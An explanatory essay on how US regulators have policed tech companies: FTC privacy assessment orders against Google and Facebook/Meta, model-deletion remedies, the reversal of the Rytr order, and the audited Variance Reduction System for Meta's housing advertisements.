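Google and Facebook both chose a type of assessment called an attestation. The company's managers first list the privacy controls they say they have, known as management assertions. The assessor then looks for evidence that each control exists and operates, and signs an opinion that the controls give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Because the managers write the list, it will probably omit any risk they have overlooked. Gray points out that most FTC privacy cases arise from such oversights.

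Google's list had seven points, including a written privacy program, employees who worked on it, and adjustments to it when the business changed. The assessor confirmed these points with evidence such as a published privacy policy, training for some employees, and a form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue arose. An auditor checking a password rule would try to open an account with a weak password, while an assessor may only confirm that the rule exists. One security expert quoted by Gray compares attestation to a high jump "over a bar of their own design", because companies set the standard they are assessed against.

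Chris Hoofnagle, a law scholar at Berkeley, made a similar complaint in 2016. In an abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, he wrote that policymakers wrongly believe assessments are as rigorous as formal audits, and that accounting firms have built a lucrative business on them. William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to supervise these companies "on the cheap".

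A firm that has never listed its privacy controls may still learn something by doing so, and the FTC lacked the staff to inspect every company itself. Assessors can also find real weaknesses, as the accounting firm PwC did at Facebook in 2013. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports what happened after that finding.

Facebook gave makers of phones and other devices special access to profile data if they went through a certification process. PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked what the manufacturers told it, and warned that this made faulty privacy settings harder to detect. Facebook then changed the control so that, for the next two assessments, manufacturers only had to agree to its data use policy. PwC tested this and reported no exceptions. The order allowed the change because it let the company set the standard. Vladeck told MLex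 that, knowing what the FTC knew by then, "we probably would write [the orders] differently".

### Google's early breach

The FTC's order against Google arose from Buzz, a social network that Google added to Gmail in February 2010. By default, Buzz made public the names of the people a user emailed most. The settlement, final in October 2011, was the first in which the FTC required a comprehensive privacy program.

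Google faced new privacy allegations within months. Apple's Safari browser blocked most tracking cookies, the small files that advertisers use to recognize a visitor across websites. Google had told Safari users that this default setting would keep them from being tracked, but its code exploited an exception to place cookies anyway. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered the code, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in February 2012. In August Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year, without admitting a breach. It was the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a violation of one of its orders.

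PwC was Google's assessor too. According to MLex, PwC concluded in its 2012 report that Google "has implemented and maintains a comprehensive Privacy Program". This may have been true in the sense the attestation required, but none of the seven points covered whether Google's statements to Safari users matched what its code did.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The FTC's 2012 complaint against Facebook identified the weakness that later caused the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A user could restrict a profile to "Only Friends", but any app that one of those friends installed could still read much of it. A birthday reminder app could collect the birthdays of its users' friends, even if those friends had not installed it.

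The order allowed Facebook to keep running its platform this way as long as it did not mislead people about it. Commissioner Thomas Rosch dissented, partly because he doubted that the order clearly covered deception by the apps themselves. The majority answered that Facebook would be liable whenever an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's own promises.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. Through their friends, the app reached as many as 87 million profiles, and Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not tell the affected users or the public. Most people first heard about it from newspapers in March 2018.

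PwC's second assessment covered the two years to February 2015, during which Kogan was collecting the data, and its third covered the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook found out. Both concluded that the privacy controls were effective. EPIC (2018), a privacy organization, obtained a redacted copy of the third assessment under the Freedom of Information Act. The redactions leave it unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Kogan. PwC may well have followed its professional standards throughout, which would reflect worse on the order than if PwC had been careless.

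### The 5 billion dollar penalty

In July 2019 the government sued Facebook for breaking the 2012 order and announced a settlement on the same day. The complaint alleged that Facebook had misrepresented how much control users had over their data and what data it gave to third parties, and that it had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program. For example, Facebook had removed a warning about friends' apps from its main privacy page four months after the 2012 order became final, although the apps could still collect users' data.

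Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. This figure did not come from a formula. At the 2019 maximum of $42,530 per violation, counting each of 87 million users as one violation would have allowed a penalty of $3.7 trillion, so the statutory limit gave negotiators almost no guidance. Facebook's share price rose on the day reporters first revealed the amount.

The FTC (2019) also announced cases against Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive Alexander Nix, and Kogan. The agency's settlement with Facebook, however, resolved claims against Facebook's officers and directors over the 2012 order, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Commissioner Rohit Chopra attacked this term in his dissent. He and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, who also dissented, thought the deal left the company's business model unchanged. Judge Timothy Kelly in Washington approved the settlement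 in April 2020 despite evident misgivings about the alleged conduct, because courts owe the government deference when it settles.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) reads in places like a list of what had gone wrong with the assessments.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessor | An FTC official | An FTC official and a committee of independent directors |
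| What counts as evidence | Whatever the profession generally accepts | Findings may not rest primarily on management's assertions, and the assessor must list the evidence |
| Weaknesses | No express duty to look for them | The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses |
| What Facebook must tell the assessor | No express rule | All material facts |
| Who receives the report | The FTC gets the first one, and later ones on request | The FTC gets every one within 10 days |
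| Misuse of data by an app | No duty to report it | A report to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days if it affects 500 or more users |
| Who vouches for compliance | The company | The chief executive and compliance officers, every quarter and every year |

The independent directors on Facebook's privacy committee meet the assessor each quarter without managers present. Removing a director for good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, so Mark Zuckerberg, who controls more than half of them, cannot do it alone. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launch.

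Some of the duties are less strict than they appear. Zuckerberg has to certify compliance, but he may rely solely on his own knowledge, statements from subordinates and summary reports, so it would be hard to hold him responsible for a false certificate if his staff had misled him. Facebook still selects the assessor. The order forbids Facebook to advertise using phone numbers that users had supplied to secure their accounts, but it otherwise sets few limits on how much data Facebook may collect or how it profits from that data, provided that Facebook is truthful and obtains consent where the order requires it. (Separate settlements govern its housing advertisements.) The order lasts until April 2040 at the earliest.

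Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, announced in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the first report under the new system had gone to the FTC. He wrote that the agreement had improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy. The public could hardly judge that claim, as MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* found page after page blacked out. One legible passage said that Facebook had in effect created a new privacy program. The company, by then renamed Meta, said that the FTC had decided on the redactions with advice from Meta and the assessor.

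### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program. This is the best evidence that the 2020 changes worked, because none of PwC's three reports had led to such an accusation. The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and had misstated how much data some app developers could still access.

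The FTC proposed to rewrite its order against Meta. The changes would have barred Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, for example by using it to target advertisements or train algorithms. They would also have barred it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy program had no gaps. The vote was 3–0, but Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data* records that Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya doubted whether the ban on using minors' data was related closely enough to the earlier violations.

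Meta denied the allegations and challenged the FTC's power to make the change. For the 2020 deal, Kelly signed a court order covering the payment and Facebook's consent to new terms, and four days later the FTC issued an administrative order containing those terms. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency modify its own orders when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. In the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the commissioners concluded that this power extends to orders a company has agreed to. Meta's lawyer had argued the opposite at a hearing (transcript in FTC, 2024), saying that the agency could not reopen the order in this way even if every allegation were true.

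Judge Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction to stop the FTC. An appeals court reversed him in May 2025, as MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports, and sent the case back. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) shows that the dispute was inactive from August to December 2025 and the two sides finished a new round of written arguments in May 2026. A separate suit, in which Meta argues that the FTC's procedure is unconstitutional, has been on hold since June 2025.

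The government argues that Meta signed in 2020 knowing that the statute let the FTC modify its orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that by November 2026 Meta's lawyer was telling Kelly that only his court had jurisdiction over the settlement. If Meta wins, the FTC will probably have to ask a judge for any tougher terms and show why circumstances justify them, much as a city does when it wants a decree loosened.

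Three and a half years after the FTC proposed them, the new restrictions have not taken effect, and the 2020 terms still apply. Other governments have moved faster. Twenty-nine states obtained their consent judgment in August 2026. That autumn, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about privacy, including after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The amount is five times the FTC's penalty, but the order followed a trial and Meta can appeal it, whereas the FTC collected its penalty in 2020.

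### Orders to destroy a model

Neither Facebook order required the company to give up software it had built from users' data. The 2020 order required Facebook to delete certain users' facial recognition templates, the strings of numbers that a program uses to recognize a particular person, unless those users gave clear consent. But Facebook could keep the software trained on their photographs. When it closed its face recognition feature in 2021, it deleted more than a billion templates but kept DeepFace, the program that had generated them.

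A machine learning model is the set of numbers left after a program has adjusted itself to many examples. Once trained, the model works without the examples, so a company ordered to delete only the data may lose very little. An order for model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, covers the model as well. The FTC first required this in December 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, to destroy any algorithms or equations derived from Facebook data.

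Everalbum, a California company whose Ever app stored photographs, was the first working business to face such a demand. In 2017 the app began grouping users' photographs by the faces in them. The company said it would do this only for users who switched the feature on, but for most users it was on by default, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. It kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

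Under the order, which became final in May 2021, Everalbum had 30 days to delete those former users' photographs and videos. It had 90 days to delete face templates made without consent, along with every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Because of the words "in part", Everalbum could have to delete a model developed with even one unlawfully used face. Chopra called the order a course correction because the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

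Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the models, and nobody outside the company had to verify the deletion. The FTC could have demanded records or testimony, but an inspector who finds no model on a server cannot tell whether a copy exists elsewhere. The company, by then renamed Paravision, said that it had released a new face recognition model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever users. If so, the order made the company destroy a model it had replaced eight months earlier. Paravision also kept its engineers' experience and any customers it had gained with the old model.

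In 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. Children could get past the age check by claiming to be older, and the company had allegedly collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the government could obtain for a first offence because the settlement was a court order under a children's privacy statute. WW also had to delete the data collected illegally from children under 13 and destroy any models or algorithms built with it. Here too the company itself had to confirm the destruction.

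The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned harm from using a model as well as from building one. Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid ran face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that employees had followed, searched or accused innocent customers. One of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it.

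Rite Aid denied the allegations but agreed not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images it had collected for the system and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and to instruct outside companies that had received the images to do the same. Any similar system after the ban would need regular testing for accuracy and bias. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to supervise its suppliers properly, violating a 2010 FTC order on protecting customers' information.

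The ban was probably more useful than the deletion. Rite Aid had bought its software from vendors, whose general face-matching models may not have been trained on the chain's images, so other shops could keep using them. The terms also did nothing for the customers employees had wrongly accused. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, with most of the ban still to run.

### Is model deletion a good remedy?

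In *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), Slaughter argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it. If the company had to delete only the data, the deletion would be a minor inconvenience, because it could keep the model it had already trained. In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), law professor Tiffany Li adds a technical reason to delete the model too. A trained model carries what she calls an algorithmic shadow, a lasting imprint of the people whose data went into it, which remains after their records are deleted.

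Li also warns that destroying a model may ruin a start-up that has only one, while a large company can afford to train another. Christina Lee goes further in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), arguing that the remedy is often a poor fit because many firms contribute to a modern AI system. One company gathers the data, another trains the model and others build products on it. Destroying the model can then hurt customers who did nothing wrong, while the firm that broke the law bears only part of the loss.

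The cases so far lend some support to both sides. Everalbum gathered the data, trained the model and sold it, so the remedy fell on the right party, though apparently too late to matter much. In the Rite Aid case, different companies held these roles. None of the cases involved a general-purpose model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train on data from countless sources. Slaughter's argument would apply to such a model in principle, but an order with a phrase like "in whole or in part" would require destroying the entire model because of a tiny fraction of its training data. Regulators would find that hard to defend and might well settle for less.

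### Rytr and the reversal of an order

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that included a tool for writing customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool's likely only use was to produce fake reviews. The tool generated convincing reviews from minimal input, adding specific details that the user had never supplied. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC said in its complaint that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials, and the order became final on December 16, 2024. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

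Donald Trump returned to the presidency a month later and made Ferguson the FTC's chairman. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Reed Smith notes that the FTC also had to review investigations begun under the previous administration. On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order by a 2–0 vote. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, called this the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

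The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the agency acted on its own initiative and with Rytr's consent. The main reason it gives is that the 2024 complaint did not describe a violation of the law. The complaint had accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. The FTC now said that this theory applies only in limited situations, such as when a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product or has reason to know that a customer will break the law with it. Rytr's tool could produce an honest first draft for a real customer to edit. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one.

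The complaint had also alleged that Rytr's tool was unfair to consumers, a claim that requires a substantial injury that the tool's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC found that the complaint showed no likely injury and gave no evidence for discounting the benefits. It concluded that an order that corrected no violation protected nobody and burdened a young industry. Ferguson had written in 2024 that the theory against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils and printers.

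The reply to this argument draws on the original complaint. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's tool could invent a customer's experience with a product. Someone writing one honest review does not need thousands of drafts, so the volume suggested that some subscribers were producing fake reviews. The 2025 decision mentions users who generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews, well below the figure Hogan Lovells reports. The ban was also narrow, since Rytr could keep selling all its other writing tools.

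A stronger objection to the method is that parties settle to avoid deciding whether the complaint would have succeeded. If an agency may cancel an order because its own complaint now looks weak, few consent orders are safe after an election. A federal court asked to modify a decree would normally look for a significant change in facts or law. In that year, the FTC's leadership and its instructions from the White House had changed, but nothing relevant about Rytr's product or Section 5 had. The FTC relied instead on the "public interest" part of Section 5(b), the same provision it cites for tightening Meta's order. Rytr agreed to the change and Meta did not, so the courts may yet treat the two cases differently. But if the provision lets the FTC strengthen an old order, it also lets the FTC cancel one, and no party is left to appeal when the company consents.

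Ferguson's side can point out that posting fake reviews remains illegal and that the FTC still pursues it. In May 2026 the government sued the company B.E.S.T. GDR over fake reviews, among other practices, under the FTC's 2024 rule on reviews. This approach punishes the business that deceives its customers rather than the toolmaker, and it requires finding such businesses one at a time.

The FTC continues to issue orders about AI, mostly against companies that exaggerate what it can do. In March 2026 a court entered an agreed order against Air AI, which the FTC had accused of deceiving buyers of its software and of licences to resell it. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000. The FTC charged that they had lied to customers about "Active Listening", a supposedly AI-powered marketing service they sold. The agency also enforces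 its older orders. In September 2025 the data company Dun & Bradstreet agreed to pay a civil penalty over alleged breaches of a 2022 order. The case concerned misleading customers about subscription renewals and credit scores, and a court entered the settlement as an order in January 2026.

The FTC has begun to warn companies against some of the changes that states demand. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a policy statement, proposed by July 2026, under which a company risks a federal charge of deceiving consumers if it alters its model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. The proposal concerns legislation, but a company that made the same alteration under a settlement with a state attorney general could also risk an FTC charge.

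## Facebook's housing advertisements, 2019 to 2026

In January 2023, under a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company, Meta, began adjusting which users its algorithm showed housing advertisements to. The change was meant to make the people who saw an advertisement more similar, by sex and race, to the people who could have seen it. The settlement set numerical targets, and an outside firm checked the results every four months. The targets made compliance easier to judge than under Meta's privacy orders from the FTC, which required a "reasonably designed" program.

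The case arose under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertisements on grounds such as race, religion, sex and disability. Anyone can read a discriminatory advertisement in a newspaper, but the people an advertiser excludes on Facebook never learn that the advertisement existed.

A Facebook advertiser first describes an audience, such as adults near Atlanta who are interested in buying a home. Facebook's software then selects which of those people see the advertisement, because the budget rarely covers all of them. The first settlement dealt mainly with the advertiser's choice of audience, and the second with the software's selection within that audience.

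### What the 2019 settlement removed

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. Facebook promised to catch discriminatory advertisements. A year later reporters found they could still exclude Black users, as well as Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, and others sued Facebook, which settled in March 2019.

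The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) restates the main terms of that deal, which Facebook had put into practice by December 2019. Facebook stopped letting housing advertisers use any targeting option that described a legally protected group or seemed associated with one. It began screening advertisements before publication to identify those about housing. It also put all active housing advertisements into a library that anyone could search, so that people could find advertisements the software had not shown them.

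Facebook also had to change Lookalike Audience, a popular tool that took an advertiser's list of existing customers and found other users who resembled them. Removing targeting options was not enough, because if a landlord's tenants were nearly all white, the lookalikes might be too. For housing ads, Facebook replaced the tool with a modified version called Special Ad Audience.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an audit of both tools that Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published in 2022. The auditors found that demographic bias persisted in the substitute's audiences, despite the changes that the settlement had required. An algorithm can produce this bias without data on anyone's race. If the landlord's tenants tend to like certain bands and follow certain churches, software that looks for people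 with the same tastes will find mostly people of the same race.

ProPublica also tested the new arrangements with researchers from Northeastern University and Upturn, a research and advocacy group. They found that the audience varied with the advertisement's content. For example, the number of women who saw an opening for a janitor depended partly on how Facebook's software interpreted the picture and text. Some advertisers were surprised that they could not reach a diverse audience even when they tried. Taking options away from advertisers could not correct this skew, because they had not chosen it.

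### A deal that depended on software nobody had built

The federal housing department charged Facebook with discrimination on March 28, 2019, one day before the Alliance's settlement took effect. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, and the two sides postponed the lawsuit for three years while they negotiated. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department filed its complaint and the settlement together. Judge John Koeltl in Manhattan, who had also handled the Alliance's case, signed the settlement five days later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the case was the first federal suit to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the statute allowed.

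The settlement agreement was in effect a consent judgment, because it was also a final judgment with an injunction, and Koeltl retained jurisdiction for its whole term. It tightened the 2019 terms and allowed the federal government to enforce them. Before offering housing advertisers a new targeting option, Meta had to give the Justice Department 30 days to object, and any unresolved objection went to the judge. Meta also had to stop using Special Ad Audience, which it had introduced three years earlier as the remedy, for housing ads by the end of 2022.

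The most important term required Meta to invent a Variance Reduction System to correct the software's own choices. In June 2022 nobody knew how well such a system could work, so the agreement left the targets blank. Meta had until December to build and test the system, with monthly meetings to discuss progress. If the two sides then agreed on targets, the judgment would last four years from its entry; otherwise it would become void and the government could go to court.

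This arrangement meant the government did not have to guess at a target that might have proved trivial or impossible to meet. It also gave Meta a reason to produce something credible. But Meta ran the tests and proposed the targets, so the final figures probably reflect what its engineers were confident of achieving. After a short extension, the parties reached agreement on January 9, 2023, and Meta turned on the system that day.

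### How the system measures a skewed audience

An *impression* is one display of an advertisement to a user. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any advertisement on Meta's apps in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is the part of that group to whom Meta has shown this particular advertisement.

The system compares two ratios for each demographic group. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all impressions, from every advertiser, that the eligible audience received over those 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of this advertisement's impressions.

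The eligible ratio gives more weight to people who use the apps more. Suppose an eligible audience has 100 men and 100 women, and in the past month each man saw 200 advertisements and each woman saw 300. Women then account for 60% of the impressions, so a housing advertisement would count as perfectly balanced if women received 60% of its impressions. The ratio also takes the advertiser's choices as given, so the system corrects only the skew that Meta's own software adds. If a developer aims an advertisement at a mostly white area, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and the system will treat that as the correct result.

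The variance of an advertisement is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, added up over all the groups

In an example from Imana and colleagues, the eligible ratios are 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, but the advertisement goes to men 40% of the time and to women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced impression twice, as a surplus in one group and a shortage in the other. Statisticians call this measure the earth mover's distance.

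For race, the system uses four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and everyone else. An advertisement can miss one of these groups entirely and still meet the 10% variance limit that the parties adopted. Suppose African American users account for 8% of the eligible impressions and the advertisement reaches none of them, while the other groups share the surplus. The variance is then 8%.

Meta takes a user's sex from the profile, but it does not store anyone's race. It estimates race from surname and postal area, using census figures, and assigns a person to a group when the estimated probability reaches 50%. It then uses differential privacy, adding random noise to the totals so that nobody can identify individuals from them.

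### How it changes who sees an advertisement

Whenever Meta has space to show a user an advertisement, its software holds an auction. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. The advertisement with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will click, or do whatever else the advertiser wants. This prediction can skew who sees an advertisement without anyone intending it. If the software predicts that women are less likely to click on an advertisement, the advertisement will lose more of the auctions to be shown to women.

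The Variance Reduction System adjusts an advertisement's bid by multiplying it. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a rival with 0.30. If the system raises the bid by half, to 15, the total becomes 0.35 and the housing advertisement wins. The system can also lower the bid when a group has already seen more than its share of the advertisement.

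A machine learning module chooses whether to adjust up or down. It receives the latest noisy measurement of variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the user, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to bring the ratios closer together. To steer advertisements back towards the group that is missing out, the new system relies on the same correlations between people's behaviour and their race that defeated the 2019 remedy.

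### The targets and the results

The parties agreed on targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 10% or 5%, rather than requiring every advertisement to be balanced. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed level. A letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists one set of targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions and a stricter set for those with more than 1,000, which made up the vast majority.

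Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results. The table shows the figures for the larger advertisements from three of its reports, the latest of which is *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (October 2024).

| Share of ads with more than 1,000 impressions that had | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
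| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test in these reports, though its margins on race were narrow at first. Guidehouse recorded that 81.3% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions were within 10% by race in late 2023, against a target of 80.1%. By the summer of 2024 the figure had risen to 83.8%. Meta's results kept improving after the targets stopped rising, possibly because it kept improving the system.

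If Meta fell short in one period, it only had to explain the cause and describe its remedy. If it fell short in two periods in a row, the parties could start a formal dispute, which normally allowed at least 60 more days for talks. By this route, about ten months could pass between the start of a failure and a motion in court.

### What the reviewer could not check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. The agreement excluded any reviewer who had already worked for either side in the matter. Meta paid Guidehouse's fees, just as companies under FTC orders pay their assessors, but Guidehouse had a specific number to test, and the public could read detailed reports of how it did so.

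For every housing advertisement with at least 300 impressions, Meta sent Guidehouse the eligible and actual impression counts for each group, along with the variance Meta had calculated, under a coded identifier. Guidehouse applied the formula to these counts and compared its coverage figures with Meta's. They differed by 0.0 percentage points on every measure. This is good evidence that Meta did its arithmetic correctly, but little evidence that the counts were right, because both calculations used the same counts.

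Guidehouse had no data on individual users, which its reports call "not available". To examine the earlier steps, it invented 10 million users with surnames and postal areas, matched them with 10,000 invented advertisements, and had Meta process them. It could then check whether Meta's software drew fair samples and estimated race as the agreement described.

Meta measures an eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users. While investigating the results for the invented users, Meta discovered that its live system was often returning fewer people than requested. About a tenth of the samples from late November and December 2023 had less than three quarters of the intended number. Meta replaced the faulty component in January 2024. In its next report, Guidehouse noted that Meta's calculation had left out some advertisements labelled as both housing and another category, such as credit.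 Meta still passed when Guidehouse included them.

Guidehouse also recalculated the results for the summer of 2024 on the pessimistic assumption that every advertisement with a badly undersized sample or seriously inconsistent counts had failed. The largest drop was from 83.8% to 83.0%, still well above the target of 80.1%, so the kinds of faults it knew about were too small to matter.

The larger gaps lay outside Guidehouse's task. It ran no test advertisements, so it could not check Meta's counts against its own observations. It received no information on what advertisers paid, and its data did not show how many different people had seen each advertisement, because the agreement was based on impressions. The noise that protects users' privacy would also have made it hard to tell whether a count was false or had only been changed by the noise.

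The judgment let the reviewer, Guidehouse, request more information if necessary to verify the targets, and the judge could settle any dispute over a request. No such dispute had reached the docket by November 2025. Guidehouse may have thought it had what it needed, because the targets required so little information about the people who were shown the ads.

### An independent test with 36 pairs of advertisements

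Imana and colleagues, from Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system as ordinary customers. They ran each advertisement twice, once with the housing label, which switches the system on, and once without it. Any difference between the two runs should come from the system.

The researchers could not use real housing advertisements, because Meta may reject those that lack the label. They instead used a hair product advertisement that they expected to skew towards Black women, a golf advertisement that they expected to skew towards white men, two university advertisements, and one each for insurance and financial services. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

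The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which state race and sex. Each audience list had 30,000 people, split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an advertisement but not their race. The researchers therefore took only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from the rest, so that a viewer's region revealed their race. They tested six advertisements for differences by both race and sex, with three separate audiences for each test, which gave 36 pairs.

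The system worked as the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. In the tests by sex, 15 of the 18 advertisements were already within 5% without the system, so there was less to correct. These tests were the first confirmation from outside Meta's own data that the system worked as Guidehouse had verified.

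Across all the pairs, the labelled advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. With a fixed budget, these are nearly the same finding. The correction leaves the advertiser with a smaller audience, while Meta can still collect the same $20.

A smaller audience might be acceptable if the people who had been missing out gained from the change. The researchers checked this for the hair advertisement, which normally went mostly to Black users and to women. Turning the system on reduced the number of Black users and women who saw it, as expected. But in four of the six comparisons, the number of white users or men also fell, and the gap narrowed because the group that had seen the advertisement more lost more viewers. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *levelling down*. Six comparisons of a single product cannot establish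 how often this happens with housing advertisements, but they show that an advertisement can meet the target this way.

### Job, credit and college advertisements

The judgment covered only housing, a category that included mortgages and home insurance, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States. Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced the extension in October 2023 in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) and said the system would soon come to Canada.

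Imana and colleagues tested the voluntary version by labelling the hair advertisement as a job or credit offer. Black users received 60–65% of the impressions with no label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label, which was close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. With the job or credit label, the variance stayed above 10%, so the system had little effect. Meta had published no targets for these categories, and no reviewer checked them. The evidence is limited to one advertisement and three audiences, but the result was the same each time. The court-ordered version performed much better than the voluntary one, although Meta says both use the same technology.

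College advertisements had neither kind of protection. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company steers advertisements for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and those for public colleges disproportionately to white users. The North Carolina experiment is relevant because two of its six advertisements were for universities. Both had a variance by race above 10% in every test without the housing label, and below 10% with it. Meta already had a tool that could reduce such a skew, but the judgment did not require the company to use it for college advertisements.

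### Meeting the target without reducing the harm

The experiment measured what Meta's system did. Imana and colleagues also examined what the settlement would have allowed a less scrupulous company to do, and found that the choice of metric would have given such a company a lot of leeway.

One weakness is that the measure counts impressions rather than people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women. If 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero, and the advertisement counts as perfectly fair even though it reached only one woman.

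Another weakness is that the target counts advertisements rather than impressions. To meet the target for race, 81% of the advertisements must be within 10%, and the company may choose which 19% are not. If 81 of 100 advertisements have 2,000 impressions each and the other 19 have 32,000 each, the company can meet the target by correcting only the 81 small ones. The 19 large advertisements account for 608,000 of the 770,000 impressions, so 79% of impressions would remain uncorrected.

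Impressions are about as concentrated as that in real advertising. The researchers sampled roughly 33,000 political advertisements that ran on Meta's apps in 2024 and had 1.3 billion impressions in total. Leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of the impressions, whereas leaving out a random 19% would exempt about 19%. The stricter test, which requires 61% of advertisements to be within 5%, is even easier to satisfy this way, because leaving out the largest 39% would exempt 90.3% of the impressions. The terms permit this, so it would be circumvention rather than breach.

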